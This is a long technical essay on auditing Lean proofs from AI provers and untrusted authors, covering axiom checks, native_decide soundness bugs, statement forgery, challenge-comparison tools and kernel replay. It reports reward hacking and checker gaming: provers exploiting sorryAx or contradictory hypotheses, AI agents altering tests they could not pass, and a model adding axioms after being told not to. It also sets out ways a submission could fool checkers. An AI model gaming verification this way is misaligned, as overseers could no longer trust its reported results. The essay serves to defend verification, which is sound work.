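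The clean results also need qualification. Goedel's model had no invalid successes on any benchmark, which is strong evidence because it solved a good number of PutnamBench problems. The evidence for Kimina's model is weaker because the main PutnamBench results list only the other two models. DeepSeek's model produced the suspicious pattern for 1 of 200 problems on one of the physics sets, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model knew too little formal physics to build the context that the exploit needs. They also removed only proofs that depend on `sorryAx`, and a proof resting on another unapproved axiom would not have met their definition of an exploit.

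Vamshi and Yang call the procedure "kernel-level" auditing, but the name is an overstatement because `#print axioms` does not run the kernel. They acknowledge this limit later, writing that the audit verifies dependencies "as reported by Lean" and does not independently validate the mathematics.

### The command runs in the author's environment

Lean's own reporting has been faulty. While investigating the DeepSeek proofs on a current version of Lean, Zhu found a theorem that plainly rested on `sorry` but for which `#print axioms` listed no axioms. The output for the same file was correct in Lean 4.18.0 and wrong in the new release, 4.19.0. The new version elaborated proofs in parallel and kept two records of what it had accepted. After a certain kind of error, the theorem was in the general record but not in the kernel's. The command found the theorem's name in the general record, found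 no proof to follow in the kernel's, and reported that the theorem depended on no axioms.

Rute at first announced this as the fault that the model had exploited. Zhu corrected him, since DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9.0 and probably never ran the command. He had triggered the new fault himself, by accident, while debugging the old one. Lean did report an error for the affected theorem, so a build and an axiom check together would have caught it. Together they also catch the older fault, where the build reports no error but the axiom check fails to find the theorem. The axiom check in Lewis's homework tool would not have detected the newer fault, because it collects axioms with the same function.

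In the discussion that followed, Patrick Massot, a mathematician and long-standing Lean user, objected to the phrase "soundness bug" because the kernel had accepted nothing false. He called the fault "a bug in a convenience command". Zhu answered that people expect the command to be correct, and that public claims that a formal proof is complete usually cite the command's output. He gave the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. Massot is right about the term, but Zhu's point matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a proof, because the command is the last check that many people run.

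Even a repaired command would run in the same process that elaborated the submitted file. Vamshi and Yang's procedure appends the command to the end of the model's code, so any changes that code made still apply. Limperg's trick would therefore still work, and so would redefining the command. Moving the command to a separate file that imports the submission only partly solves the problem, because importing a module brings in its notation and runs its initialization code.

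No one in the DeepSeek discussion had seen a model do any of this. David Xu, who had helped to re-check the miniF2F proofs, listed what a model might try, including redefining the symbols in a theorem and running operating-system commands to take over the test program. Zhu thought a model was very unlikely to run such commands, because they do not appear in training data. Alex Meiburg replied that a large language model has certainly seen Lean code that calls the operating system, and that AI agents had several times altered a test they could not pass. He still saw no need to worry until someone observed a model making such a call, and Zhu accepted the criticism. GasStationManager concluded that careful use of `#print axioms` would have caught this exploit but might not catch the next one.

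Aniva proposed building the protection into the language, with an option at the top of a file that forbids new axioms and any use of `sorry` from that point on. Mario Carneiro objected that a prover could learn to write the line that switches the option off.

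## Proofs that rely on compiled code

An axiom list can contain the results of native evaluation, as well as `sorryAx` and axioms declared by hand. The kernel accepts these results without repeating the calculations, which saves hours on some proofs. But compiled Lean code has sometimes disagreed with the kernel, and one disagreement is enough to prove any statement.

### Three ways to check that 13 is prime

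Mathlib contains a procedure that tests whether a number is prime, and a proof that the procedure always answers correctly. In Lean's terminology, a claim with such a procedure is decidable. An author has three ways to run the procedure instead of writing a proof by hand.

```lean
import Mathlib

example : Nat.Prime 13 := by decide
example : Nat.Prime 13 := by decide +kernel
example : Nat.Prime 13 := by native_decide
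```

With `decide`, the elaborator first evaluates the test by repeatedly replacing functions with their definitions and simplifying until only "true" or "false" remains. If the answer is "true", it produces a proof term that the kernel checks by evaluating the test again. Only the kernel's evaluation counts as evidence. `decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's evaluation. `native_decide` passes the test to Lean's compiler, runs the compiled code and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom stating that the test evaluates to "true".

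For 13 the choice makes no practical difference, but on larger problems the first two methods can be very slow or fail. The kernel uses a fast library for arithmetic on whole numbers, but it evaluates most other things by unfolding definitions. This works especially badly for well-founded recursion, in which a function may call itself on any input that its author has proved to be smaller. Evaluating such a function can mean evaluating that proof as well. One user found that `decide` could not confirm that 15 is not a power of a prime, although it worked for smaller numbers.

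Some tactics get around this without compiled code. For primes, Mathlib's developers recommend `norm_num`, which assembles an ordinary proof and is more efficient than evaluating the test in the kernel. According to Mathlib's notes on the tactic, the proof for a number longer than 25 bits (above about 33 million) is thousands of levels deep, and the kernel seems to run out of stack space. *Experimental cbv and cbv_decide tactic in nightly* (Różowski, 2026) introduced another tactic, `decide_cbv`, which evaluates a test without extra axioms or any trust in the compiler. It handled both 15 and an 18-digit number, but Różowski did not yet consider it ready for production use.

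### What compiled code saves

The gap between kernel and compiler is easiest to see in a project that can switch between them, such as the one described in *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026). A covering code is a set of words such that every word of the same length differs from some member in at most a fixed number of places. Checking that a set is a covering code means going through all the words of that length, which is finite but tedious. The following figures are for the project's three most demanding files, run on a server with 512 GiB of memory.

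| File | Time, kernel | Time, native | Memory, kernel | Memory, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small explicit codes | 99.5 min | 24.0 s | 58.7 GiB | 3.76 GiB |
| Small lower bounds | 103.1 s | 57.1 s | 7.46 GiB | 3.63 GiB |
| Three codes published in 1989 | 77.1 min | 37.7 s | 357.0 GiB | 3.75 GiB |

Native evaluation was about 250 times faster on the first file and 120 times faster on the third, but less than twice as fast on the second. The kernel runs used plain `decide`, so the elaborator's extra evaluation probably accounts for part of the difference. Memory use matters as much as time, because few people who want to check a proof own a machine with 357 GiB of free memory.

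Not every author who uses `native_decide` needs to. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), which certifies small circuits used in ciphers, calls it "the path of least resistance" for such proofs, but the kernel handled all of them without coming near its limit. In other projects, the kernel struggles because of how the functions were written. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, relies on 145 uses of `native_decide`. Its matrix calculations use a looping function that the kernel cannot evaluate efficiently, and moving them to the kernel would require rewriting each check and waiting far longer for the result.

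### Two versions of one function

A reader who accepts a native axiom trusts everything that helped to produce the answer. Lean's compiler translates the test into C, a C compiler turns that into machine code, and the code runs on top of Lean's runtime, which manages memory and supplies basic operations. A mistake in any of these can make the test return "true" when it should not.

The hand-written replacements are a larger problem. Many library functions have two versions. Proofs are about the logical definition, which is usually simple and slow. For compiled programs, a developer can use an annotation to attach a faster version, either another Lean function (`implemented_by`) or a piece of C (`extern`), and Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. For example, a string in the logic is an array of bytes that encode text, but a compiled program uses a different memory layout and,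 as the Lean Language Reference explains, optimized operations from the runtime.

If the logical definition of a function gives 0 for some input and the compiled version gives 1, a proof author can use `decide` to prove that the function's value there is 0 and `native_decide` to prove that it is 1. Together these give 0 = 1, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The author can choose any input, however obscure, so millions of correct runs on ordinary inputs are weak evidence that a malicious proof can't exploit the function.

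The proof's author can also write the faulty replacement. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) argued that native evaluation means trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", because any file may add extensions. He posted a file that attached a false replacement to a trivial function, used it to prove `False`, and then erased the traces, so the definitions looked normal when inspected afterwards.

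Accidental bugs have had the same effect. In October, Irving (2025) reported in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* that compiled code and the kernel gave different values for a constant of Lean's 64-bit integer type in a release candidate of Lean 4.25. Böving posted a fix within five hours. Nine months later, *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* stated that "no such bugs have been reported in practice". That may be true of the arithmetic the paper uses, but it is false for compiled Lean code in general.

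The reader also has to be sure that the right program ran. While preparing a very large computation, Tomar (2026, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*) found that Lean looks up compiled functions by name without checking that their library was built from the current definitions. In a toy example, he used a library left over from an earlier build to make Lean accept a proof of `False`, although the compiler had no bug and no annotation was false. He then stored each library under a hash of its contents, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, and recorded the hash with every result.

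Lean's runtime has also had faults. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reported that the function that allocates byte arrays could reserve far too little memory for an enormous request, and that later data could then overflow it. Memory corruption can therefore make a compiled evaluation go wrong even when the compiler has translated everything correctly.

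### Fermat's Last Theorem from a string

The security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* in September 2026, after Anthropic announced a formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The article showed a proof short enough for a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks beside it.

The function at fault was `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, which cuts a piece out of a string. For a single byte at a position astronomically far beyond the end, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while native evaluation proved that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

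Trail of Bits found the fault while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to test a new set of instructions for reviewing code, not while trying to break Lean's logic. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the unsafe memory access, which the team merged roughly three hours after the report. Another contributor removed the disagreement between the two versions five days after the report. The first version with the repair was the release candidate 4.34.0-rc1.

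Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a fault in the kernel, and the axiom list supports this. `#print axioms` listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in addition to the three standard axioms. The usual axiom check would therefore have rejected the proof, even though the check marks showed no problem.

### From shared axioms to one for each computation

That fourth name is new in Lean 4.29, released on 27 March 2026. In earlier versions, every native computation relied on the same axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The proof term contained the computation, and the kernel called the compiled code to evaluate it. The axiom list therefore showed that a proof had used compiled code, but not where or for what.

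Carneiro had complained about this in 2025. He pointed out that even in a project where everyone is honest, a sensible use of native evaluation and a careless one left the same entry in the list. Böving, who works on Lean's compiler, suggested printing the term behind each use. Carneiro replied that his example was designed to defeat that too.

*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced the replacement in February. The tactic itself now runs the computation. If the answer is "true", it adds an axiom for that one computation, with a generated name that includes the tactic's name. The kernel no longer calls the compiler. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) summarises the change as "one axiom per computation". For one test theorem, `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` replaced the shared pair of axioms. In an editor, a user can click on the name to reach the line that produced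 it.

The list of axioms is now more informative, and it can be much longer. Tomar's first proof of his matrix theorem depends on the three standard axioms and 4,381,047 native ones.

To allow native evaluation, a checking program might accept any axiom whose name fits the pattern. This is unsafe with an untrusted file, because its author can give a matching name to an axiom that asserts `False`. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation of an online proof-checking service, explains how to allow such axioms by pattern but advises against doing so for untrusted code. To accept one safely, the checker would have to confirm that the axiom states the result of a particular computation, that nobody has tampered with the functions involved, and that the computation gives that result on a machine the author has not touched. These checks would repeat most of the work that the axiom was meant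 to save.

The old axioms are deprecated but still work in Lean 4.34.1, and *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) uses them for 25 checking programs. A filter that rejects only names containing `_native` would accept these axioms.

The Lean Language Reference may not yet reflect the change. Its chapter on validating proofs still describes every native evaluation as appearing under `Lean.trustCompiler`, but that name is absent from the current axiom list of a proof like the one from Trail of Bits. Accepting only the three standard axioms is simpler and works on every version.

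### Banning native evaluation

Banning proofs that rely on compiled code is the easiest rule to apply, since it requires only the axiom list, and any kernel can fully check a proof that passes. Replaying a proof with native axioms re-checks everything except the computations, which may be most of the argument. Mathlib and comparator both reject proofs that use `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list it as a loophole in benchmark evaluation and advise benchmark maintainers to disallow it or restrict it carefully.

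There is another reason to ban `native_decide` for a learned prover. Even when the compiled code is correct, the prover can use it to solve a problem by brute calculation when the problem was meant to require an argument. Plain `decide` also allows this if the formal statement is too concrete, so banning native evaluation only partly prevents it.

Without compiled code, some proofs become slow to check, and others need a machine that the reader does not have. But authors can often avoid compiled code by designing the calculation for the kernel. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) shows that no three consecutive numbers below that bound are all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime factor occurs at least twice. The project forbids `native_decide` and splits the search into 3,204 pieces that the kernel can evaluate separately.

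### Allowing it inside a vetted tactic

`bv_decide` is the main candidate for an exception. It proves claims about bit vectors, the fixed-length strings of bits that computers use for integers. People who verify software and hardware need such claims constantly. The tactic translates the claim into a large formula about single bits and runs an outside program, a SAT solver, to show that no assignment of bits violates it. The solver returns a certificate, which is checked by compiled Lean code that Lean's developers have proved correct. A user does not have to trust the solver, but must trust Lean's compiler and the standard library's replacements.

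Böving defends the exception because this set of replacements is fixed, anyone can review it in the standard library, and it is among the most heavily used code in Lean. The manual also calls such uses "generally trustworthy". Böving explained why the kernel cannot simply do the evaluation instead. The tactic has to show that the formula matches the original claim, which it does by running the translation again inside the compiled evaluation. That translation may use a table with hundreds of thousands of entries. Carneiro suspected that the kernel could handle small cases. Böving answered that hardly anyone has small cases, and estimated that perhaps 0.1 percent of users would benefit.

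Carneiro objected that a reader who finds the axiom in a finished proof has to trust the whole process that built the file, because the axiom may not have come from the genuine `bv_decide`. His example replaced the tactic with a fake one of the same name. Böving's argument holds for a reader who runs `bv_decide` on the claim in a clean copy of Lean, but Carneiro's holds for a reader who receives a compiled proof from a stranger, or from a model trained to get proofs accepted.

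By default, Axiom Math's service allows only the three standard axioms. Users can turn on `allow_bv_decide` to also allow the axioms generated by the `bv_decide` tactic, but no others. This option has no effect before Lean 4.29, presumably because older axiom lists do not distinguish `bv_decide` from anything else.

### Asking for a certificate

With a certificate, a program outside the kernel still does the hard work, but it leaves behind data from which the kernel can confirm the answer cheaply. For the claim that 13 is prime, a classical certificate consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 12, which are 2 and 3. The checker computes three remainders on division by 13:

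- 2¹² leaves 1
- 2⁶ leaves 12
- 2⁴ leaves 3

A theorem going back to the French mathematician Édouard Lucas guarantees that n is prime if there is a base a for which a^(n − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, but a^((n − 1)/q) does not for any prime factor q of n − 1. For 13, this test is no quicker than trying divisors. For a 50-digit prime, trying divisors would take far too long, but each power needs only a few hundred multiplications. The checker also needs certificates that the large factors of n − 1 are prime. Finding the factors may be hard, but that happens outside Lean and nobody has to trust it.

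Bhavik Mehta built a tactic that divides the work this way. He explained in *Computational primality testing*, a discussion that Dima (2025) started, that the tactic takes a certificate from Mathematica, the algebra system Sage or a Lean program and produces a proof for that particular prime. If the outside program makes a mistake, the tactic fails.

*A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647* (2026) uses the same approach for a long search. An outside program writes lists of witnesses, which are numbers given with some of their prime factors. The kernel evaluates a checker that tests each listed prime with eleven divisions and confirms that the witnesses cover the whole range. The checker avoids square roots, well-founded recursion and Mathlib's finite sets, so that the kernel only has to do whole-number arithmetic and walk through lists. Each file takes about 40 seconds,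 mostly in the kernel, and the range up to 10⁸ takes about three hours of processor time.

Certificates are more work for the author, and checking the proof can still take a lot of memory. *A Lean-Certified Proof of K_8(4, 2) = 23* (2026), another result about covering codes, turns a SAT solver's certificate into an ordinary proof term. The proof also confirms an explicit code by going through cases, and replaying the main file in the kernel took 143.40 GiB of memory.

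Tomar's theorem states that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones, with arithmetic modulo 2, takes at least 23 multiplications, the number used by an algorithm from 1976. The search programs produced about 13 terabytes of certificates, too much to keep. Tomar checked them with compiled programs that he had proved correct in Lean. These ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel. The computation used about 478,000 processor-hours. As a safeguard, he re-ran 382 batches with Lean's interpreter, which does not use the compiled library, and got identical results. The interpreter still runs code from Lean's compiler, so this could not rule out a compiler fault.

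Tomar then produced a second proof in which the kernel evaluates everything. One enumeration in the first proof, with 740 billion steps, was too large for the kernel, so he replaced it with a lemma, which has a short proof, and two other enumerations that together are a tenth of the size. The second proof stores its certificates in about 14 million Lean files, and its axiom list contains only the three standard axioms.

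## Checking that the theorem proved is the theorem asked for

A theorem can use only the three standard axioms and pass the kernel, yet its statement can mean something different from what it appears to mean. Lean interprets each line of a file based on the lines above it, which the submitter also wrote.

### One text, several theorems

The plus sign has no fixed meaning in Lean. To interpret `1 + 0`, Lean searches for an instance, a registered record of how to add two values of a given type. The core library supplies one for whole numbers, but a file can register another, and Lean tries the newer one first. In Rute's example, the new instance defines addition as multiplication, so the theorem `1 + 0 = 0` is true because it means that one times zero is zero. Only the stored term records which instance the theorem uses. The commands `#check` and `#print`, which display a theorem's statement,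 still show `1 + 0 = 0` because Lean converts the term back into the usual notation before printing it.

Other features can have the same effect. `local notation` lets the author give a symbol any meaning. If the author defines `Prime` inside their own namespace, a prefix that groups related names, that definition takes precedence there over the library's `Prime`. The `variable` command declares objects and assumptions once for many theorems, so a theorem may depend on an assumption hundreds of lines above it. If the assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is true regardless of its conclusion. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, gave inconsistent variables as the simplest trick an AI might use to make a proof look believable, though he thought such tricks had been rare so far.

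Lean's options can also change what a theorem states. With `autoImplicit` on, as it is by default, Lean can treat an undeclared name in a statement as a new variable instead of reporting an error. This happened in a problem from ProverBench, the benchmark that DeepSeek released with its second prover. The problem asks for a proof that 4kxy − 1 never divides x^m + y^n. The formal version names the sum z inside one hypothesis, then concludes that 4kxy − 1 does not divide z. Outside that hypothesis z has no meaning, so Lean made it a new variable, and the theorem claims that 4kxy − 1 divides no positive whole number. But if all five variables are 1, then 4kxy − 1 is 3, which divides 3. In the *ProverBench* discussion that Rute (2025) started, Niels Voss used this case to derive a contradiction from the theorem. The formalisation error was an honest mistake, but a submitter could do the same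 on purpose.

### The judge writes the statement

The party that wants the proof can solve this problem by writing the statement itself, in a file that the submitter can't change. Here is such a challenge, a variant of `swap` with its own definition.

```lean
def Swapped (p q : Prop) : Prop := q ∧ p

theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : Swapped p q := by
  sorry
```

The submitter sends back a solution file with the same two declarations and a real proof. The judge then does the following.

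1. Compile the two files separately, so that nothing in the solution changes how Lean reads the challenge.
2. Look up `swap` in both results, and reject the solution if it has no theorem of that name.
3. Compare the two statements as kernel terms, which spell out every instance, inserted variable and assumption.
4. Compare the definitions that the statement uses, then the definitions that those use, and so on.
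5. Check the axioms and send the proof through the kernel again.

The definitions must be compared too, because the term for `swap` contains the name `Swapped` but not its definition. Otherwise, a submitter could define `Swapped p q` as `True` and prove a trivial theorem whose statement matched the judge's exactly. According to *Comparator*, the documentation of the official tool, the comparison always includes the basic declarations that have a special meaning to the kernel, even if the statement doesn't mention them.

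The judge has to trust everything the challenge imports, so Rute wanted challenge files for open problems to import nothing beyond Mathlib. Joseph Myers answered that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting definitions at the time that should move into Mathlib first.

A challenge file is useful even if someone writes it after the proof exists. A reader can inspect one page of definitions and a theorem statement instead of a million lines of Lean, and the tool then confirms that the proof proves that statement.

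Carneiro preferred not to compare two files, since Lean handles two environments badly when neither extends the other. He also disliked statements that use `sorry`, because a solver can cite the unproved theorem, though the axiom list would show this. He suggested that the judge define the proposition, as in `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ...`, and have the kernel check that the submitted theorem has that type. Rute replied that people don't train provers or grade students this way, and that it becomes awkward when the submitter has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Carneiro agreed that it was "not great".

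Ammanamanchi and colleagues share his worry about `sorry`. They recommend publishing benchmark problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which checks a statement without adding it to the environment, so nobody can cite it. That suits a published list of problems, but judging a proof by comparing compiled statements requires the declaration to exist.

### How strictly to compare

SafeVerify, which re-checked DeepSeek's proofs in 2025, compares two compiled files, the judge's and the submission. According to its documentation, the submission must contain every declaration in the judge's file, with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body. The tool replays both files before comparing them, so it doesn't rely on statements that a metaprogram may have tampered with.

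GasStationManager's tool does not replay imported files, however. When Rute asked Carneiro to try to break it, Carneiro thought it looked pretty good but noticed that a submitter who controls an imported file can put anything in that file. GasStationManager had been trusting imports because each submission to his website was a single file, which his system placed in a fixed Lean installation.

Axiom Math's `verify_proof` takes both files as text and compiles them itself. By default it replaces the submission's imports with its own. It compares the statements up to definitional equality, which counts two terms as the same if the kernel can reduce them to a common form, as it can with `2 + 1` and `3`. Users can choose a literal comparison instead, which is faster but very occasionally rejects a valid proof.

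The service trusts the Lean environment in which it runs the submission. Its documentation acknowledges that "a sufficiently creative adversary" can exploit this with metaprogramming, and recommends slower tools for untrusted code. The service also lets users list helper lemmas that may remain unproved. Since July it has skipped the proofs of those lemmas, according to Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026), so it doesn't detect errors or extra axioms in them.

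A literal comparison can reject a valid proof because the same text can produce different terms in different files, as Eric Wieser pointed out. Lean creates small helper definitions as it elaborates, for example for a pattern match, and can reuse one that the file already has. If an earlier lemma in the solution contains the same match as the theorem's statement, the statement may refer to a helper named after the lemma. The comparison then fails because the automatically generated names differ.

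In practice, most rejections seem to have causes other than an altered statement. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, had AI coding agents solve problems from several benchmarks and ran SafeVerify on the solutions that compiled without `sorry`. It accepted 203 of 234 from Claude Opus 4.5, 90 of 92 from GPT-5.1-codex and 39 of 45 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most failures came from `native_decide`, and Sonnet occasionally added axioms after Patel had told it not to. Patel mentions no altered statements but doesn't give a full breakdown of the failures.

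### What the source text is good for

Checking that the solution contains the judge's statement character for character would be simpler but unreliable. This test accepts a file that redefines addition, because the theorem's own line is unchanged, and rejects solutions that only rename a variable.

Searching the source text is still useful for finding things that comparing terms doesn't show, such as the annotations `implemented_by` and `extern`, which attach a different compiled version to a function. SafeVerify's documentation says that these are hard to catch in compiled files and suggests banning them by searching the source. This matters most when the judge has asked for a working program and a proof about it, since the program that runs may not be the one in the proof.

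Text searches also help when nobody has written a trusted statement. Oliver Dressler's checker, which *LeanParanoia* documents, takes a single theorem and no reference statement. It rejects files containing blacklisted phrases, such as `local instance` and `local notation`. Honest authors use local instances too, so the user can allow particular phrases. The checker also searches everything the theorem depends on for `sorry`, unapproved axioms and replaced functions, and replays the result. The documentation says that the tool "cannot guarantee complete soundness" and recommends a challenge and solution check for critical proofs. This is good advice, because a blacklist covers only the tricks that someone has thought of and can't be used to determine which theorem the reader wanted.

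### Challenges with a blank

Comparison is weaker when a challenge asks the submitter for an answer as well as a proof. This challenge is adapted from comparator's documentation.

```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

The submitter is supposed to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`, but can instead define `answer` as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove in one line that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The types match, the axioms are standard and the kernel accepts the proof. For every challenge of this kind, comparator's developers therefore require another reviewer, possibly a person. Axiom Math doesn't check the form of an answer either, and says that what counts as a proper "closed-form solution" is perhaps a philosophical question.

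SafeVerify lets the submitter change the body of any definition that depends on `sorry`, even indirectly. If a judge writes a complete definition `g` that calls an unfinished function `f`, the submitter can replace the bodies of both. If `g` is the specification that `f` has to meet, the submitter can then rewrite the specification. The documentation suggests making `g` take a function as its input, so that it no longer depends on `sorry`.

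To refute a problem of the form "find x", a solver should have to show that no x works. For two weeks in July 2026, Axiom Math's newly added option for disproofs required only a refutation of the statement with an answer filled in, so a solver could apparently have filled in a wrong answer and refuted that. The service now requires a proof that covers every possible answer.

### When the trusted statement is wrong

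All these tools assume that the judge's statement says what the judge meant. If it doesn't, the comparison faithfully enforces the mistake.

In May 2025 Thomas Zhu found a faulty formalization in the test half of miniF2F, `mathd_algebra_275`. In the original problem, the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 3x − 3 equals 1/5, and the task is to find the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The formal version writes the fourth root as 11 to the power `(1 / 4)`. Lean interprets that exponent as whole-number division, which drops the remainder and gives 0. The root becomes 11⁰ = 1, so the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false hypothesis, so a single tactic proves the theorem.

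DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the miniF2F problem by using its contradictory hypothesis, and Kimina-Prover didn't solve it. The problem is presumably among the 217 of 244 that DeepSeek solved, and without it the score would be 88.5% instead of 88.9%. Zhu suspected that training had taught the model to recognise and exploit faulty statements, but one problem is weak evidence for that, because a good prover should notice a contradictory hypothesis anyway. Harmonic, another company that builds provers, had already corrected the exponent in its own version of miniF2F, but few researchers used that version because Harmonic had also changed how the problems were divided into sets.

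Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) then looked for such faults systematically in 10,318 problems from five benchmarks, covering 13 published variants. They wrote 12 checkers that run inside Lean, aimed mainly at faults that arise because Lean gives every operation a value. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and the square root of −1 is 0. For each division, a checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator is not zero, and reports a finding if it can't. Other checkers search small values for a counterexample or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

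The audit produced 4,833 findings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count 398 of them as certified, meaning that a machine-checkable certificate shows the statement is unprovable or vacuous. The table gives totals across the variants of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Variants | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
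| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These are not error rates, because the variants overlap, so one fault can count several times, and most findings are warnings about places where a statement might go wrong. The totals are also rough, since the paper reports 370 findings of all kinds for ProverBench in one place and 427 of just three kinds in another.

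Even the certified figure needs care, because half of it, 199, consists of axioms declared in ProverBench, and the checker reports every such axiom without testing whether it is false. Some are plainly harmful. One file declares a general function T and then an axiom that T(1, 0) = 3. The axiom applies to every such function, and Wieser derived a contradiction from it in one line. Others only state part (a) of a problem so that part (b) can use it. The other 199 certified faults, counted across all the variants, are not axioms.

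One FormalMath problem is correct on paper but false as formalized in Lean. The task is to prove that the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 is strictly contained in the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The number 2 belongs to both sets, with a = 1 and b = 1. In Lean's natural numbers, however, 1 − 4 is 0, so b = 1 gives 5. No other value of b gives 2 either, so the formal statement is false.

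An early CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word with smallest period N. In the formal version, one hypothesis is that no number below N, including 0, is a period. But shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, which makes the theorem trivial.

Checking meaning is harder than checking arithmetic, for people and for models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems whose faults they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. The researchers also made a mistake of this kind themselves. They present a ProofNet exercise from linear algebra as defective because the formal version omits the condition that a space has finite dimension, which they call essential. The formal version is still true, and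 more general, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement in any dimension, given the axiom of choice.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Both provers scored 0 on the originals, which were unprovable. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Unprovable statements therefore lower scores, though 20 problems are too few to show by how much. Statements that are too weak raise scores. The provers' pass rates fell when Ammanamanchi and colleagues replaced weak ProofNet statements with those of ProofNet#, a human-corrected version, but the paper gives no figures. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible total is little evidence that the problems are sound.

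### A different repair

A proof can be valid even if the theorem is misstated. DeepSeek's model proved `mathd_algebra_275` as written, so every kernel should accept the proof. If a checker has a bug, its developers have to fix it and recheck every proof it accepted, because any of them may be invalid. Rechecking can't fix a wrong statement, so someone has to correct it, ask for a new proof and recalculate the score.

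People who write formal statements can catch many faults before release by trying to prove each statement's negation and to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. Rute recalled that the first DeepSeek-Prover paper described such tests, and he was surprised that the company had apparently not applied them to ProverBench. Strong provers also expose faults when nobody is looking for them. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 on Paul Erdős's list that was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared.

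Some faults are easy to prevent. Myers, who formalises olympiad problems, adds an explicit hypothesis that a formula is well defined wherever the problem's assumptions divide or take a root, and requires a proof that the conclusion is well defined too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise turning `autoImplicit` off so that a mistyped name causes an error. Since April 2026 Axiom Math's service has left it on by default, to match Lean, so a judge should turn it off in the challenge file.

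The formal statement of a famous conjecture is relatively easy to check, because many people can inspect it. Elliot Glazer thought Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis had already received thorough scrutiny. Timothy Chow pointed out that a lemma in a preprint is much harder to check, since an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the text, even when the author is honest and helpful.

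Corrections also make it harder to tell which version of a problem a prover solved. Researchers use at least five versions of miniF2F and often don't specify which in their papers. *lean eval*, a benchmark that uses comparator, gives each problem a `statement_revision` number so that researchers can report which wording the prover solved.

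## Building in a sandbox and replaying the proof outside it

Limperg's trick showed that a theorem can have the right statement and axioms without a kernel ever having checked it. Replay addresses this by sending the stored proof terms through a kernel again, without repeating the elaboration that produced them. Lean's developers provide two tools for this. The first, lean4checker, replays the binary .olean files that a build leaves on disk. The second, comparator, has a separate program convert those files to text and replays the text. The difference hardly matters for an honest author's proof, but a hostile author can exploit it.

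### Replaying the compiled files

lean4checker has changed its name. Since Lean 4.28 it has come with Lean itself as `leanchecker`, according to Reservoir's *Deprecated*, a notice in the index of Lean packages. The manual for Lean 4.31 still used the old name, so both turn up in instructions. Here are two ways to replay a module called `Main`.

```
lake env leanchecker Main
lake env leanchecker --fresh Main
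```

Without `--fresh`, the tool loads everything `Main` imports without checking it and replays only the declarations in `Main` through the kernel. With `--fresh`, it starts from an empty environment and replays the imported declarations too, on a single processor core, which can take much longer.

Suppose `Main` contains the theorem `swap` and imports `Helpers`, where a metaprogram has added a false theorem without a kernel check. If the proof of `swap` cites the false theorem, a partial replay of `Main` succeeds because it loads the imported theorem without checking it. A full replay also checks `Helpers` and fails there. Partial replay makes sense when someone trustworthy has already checked the imports, as with an official copy of Mathlib, but it is a poor choice when the submitter supplied them.

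Running `leanchecker` without a module name checks many files in parallel, each on top of its imports. It is unclear whether these include files outside the project. The original documentation lists every .olean file on the search path, including Lean's own and those of all dependencies, but the notice mentions only the project's files. Anyone who needs to be sure that a particular dependency was checked should name it or use `--fresh`.

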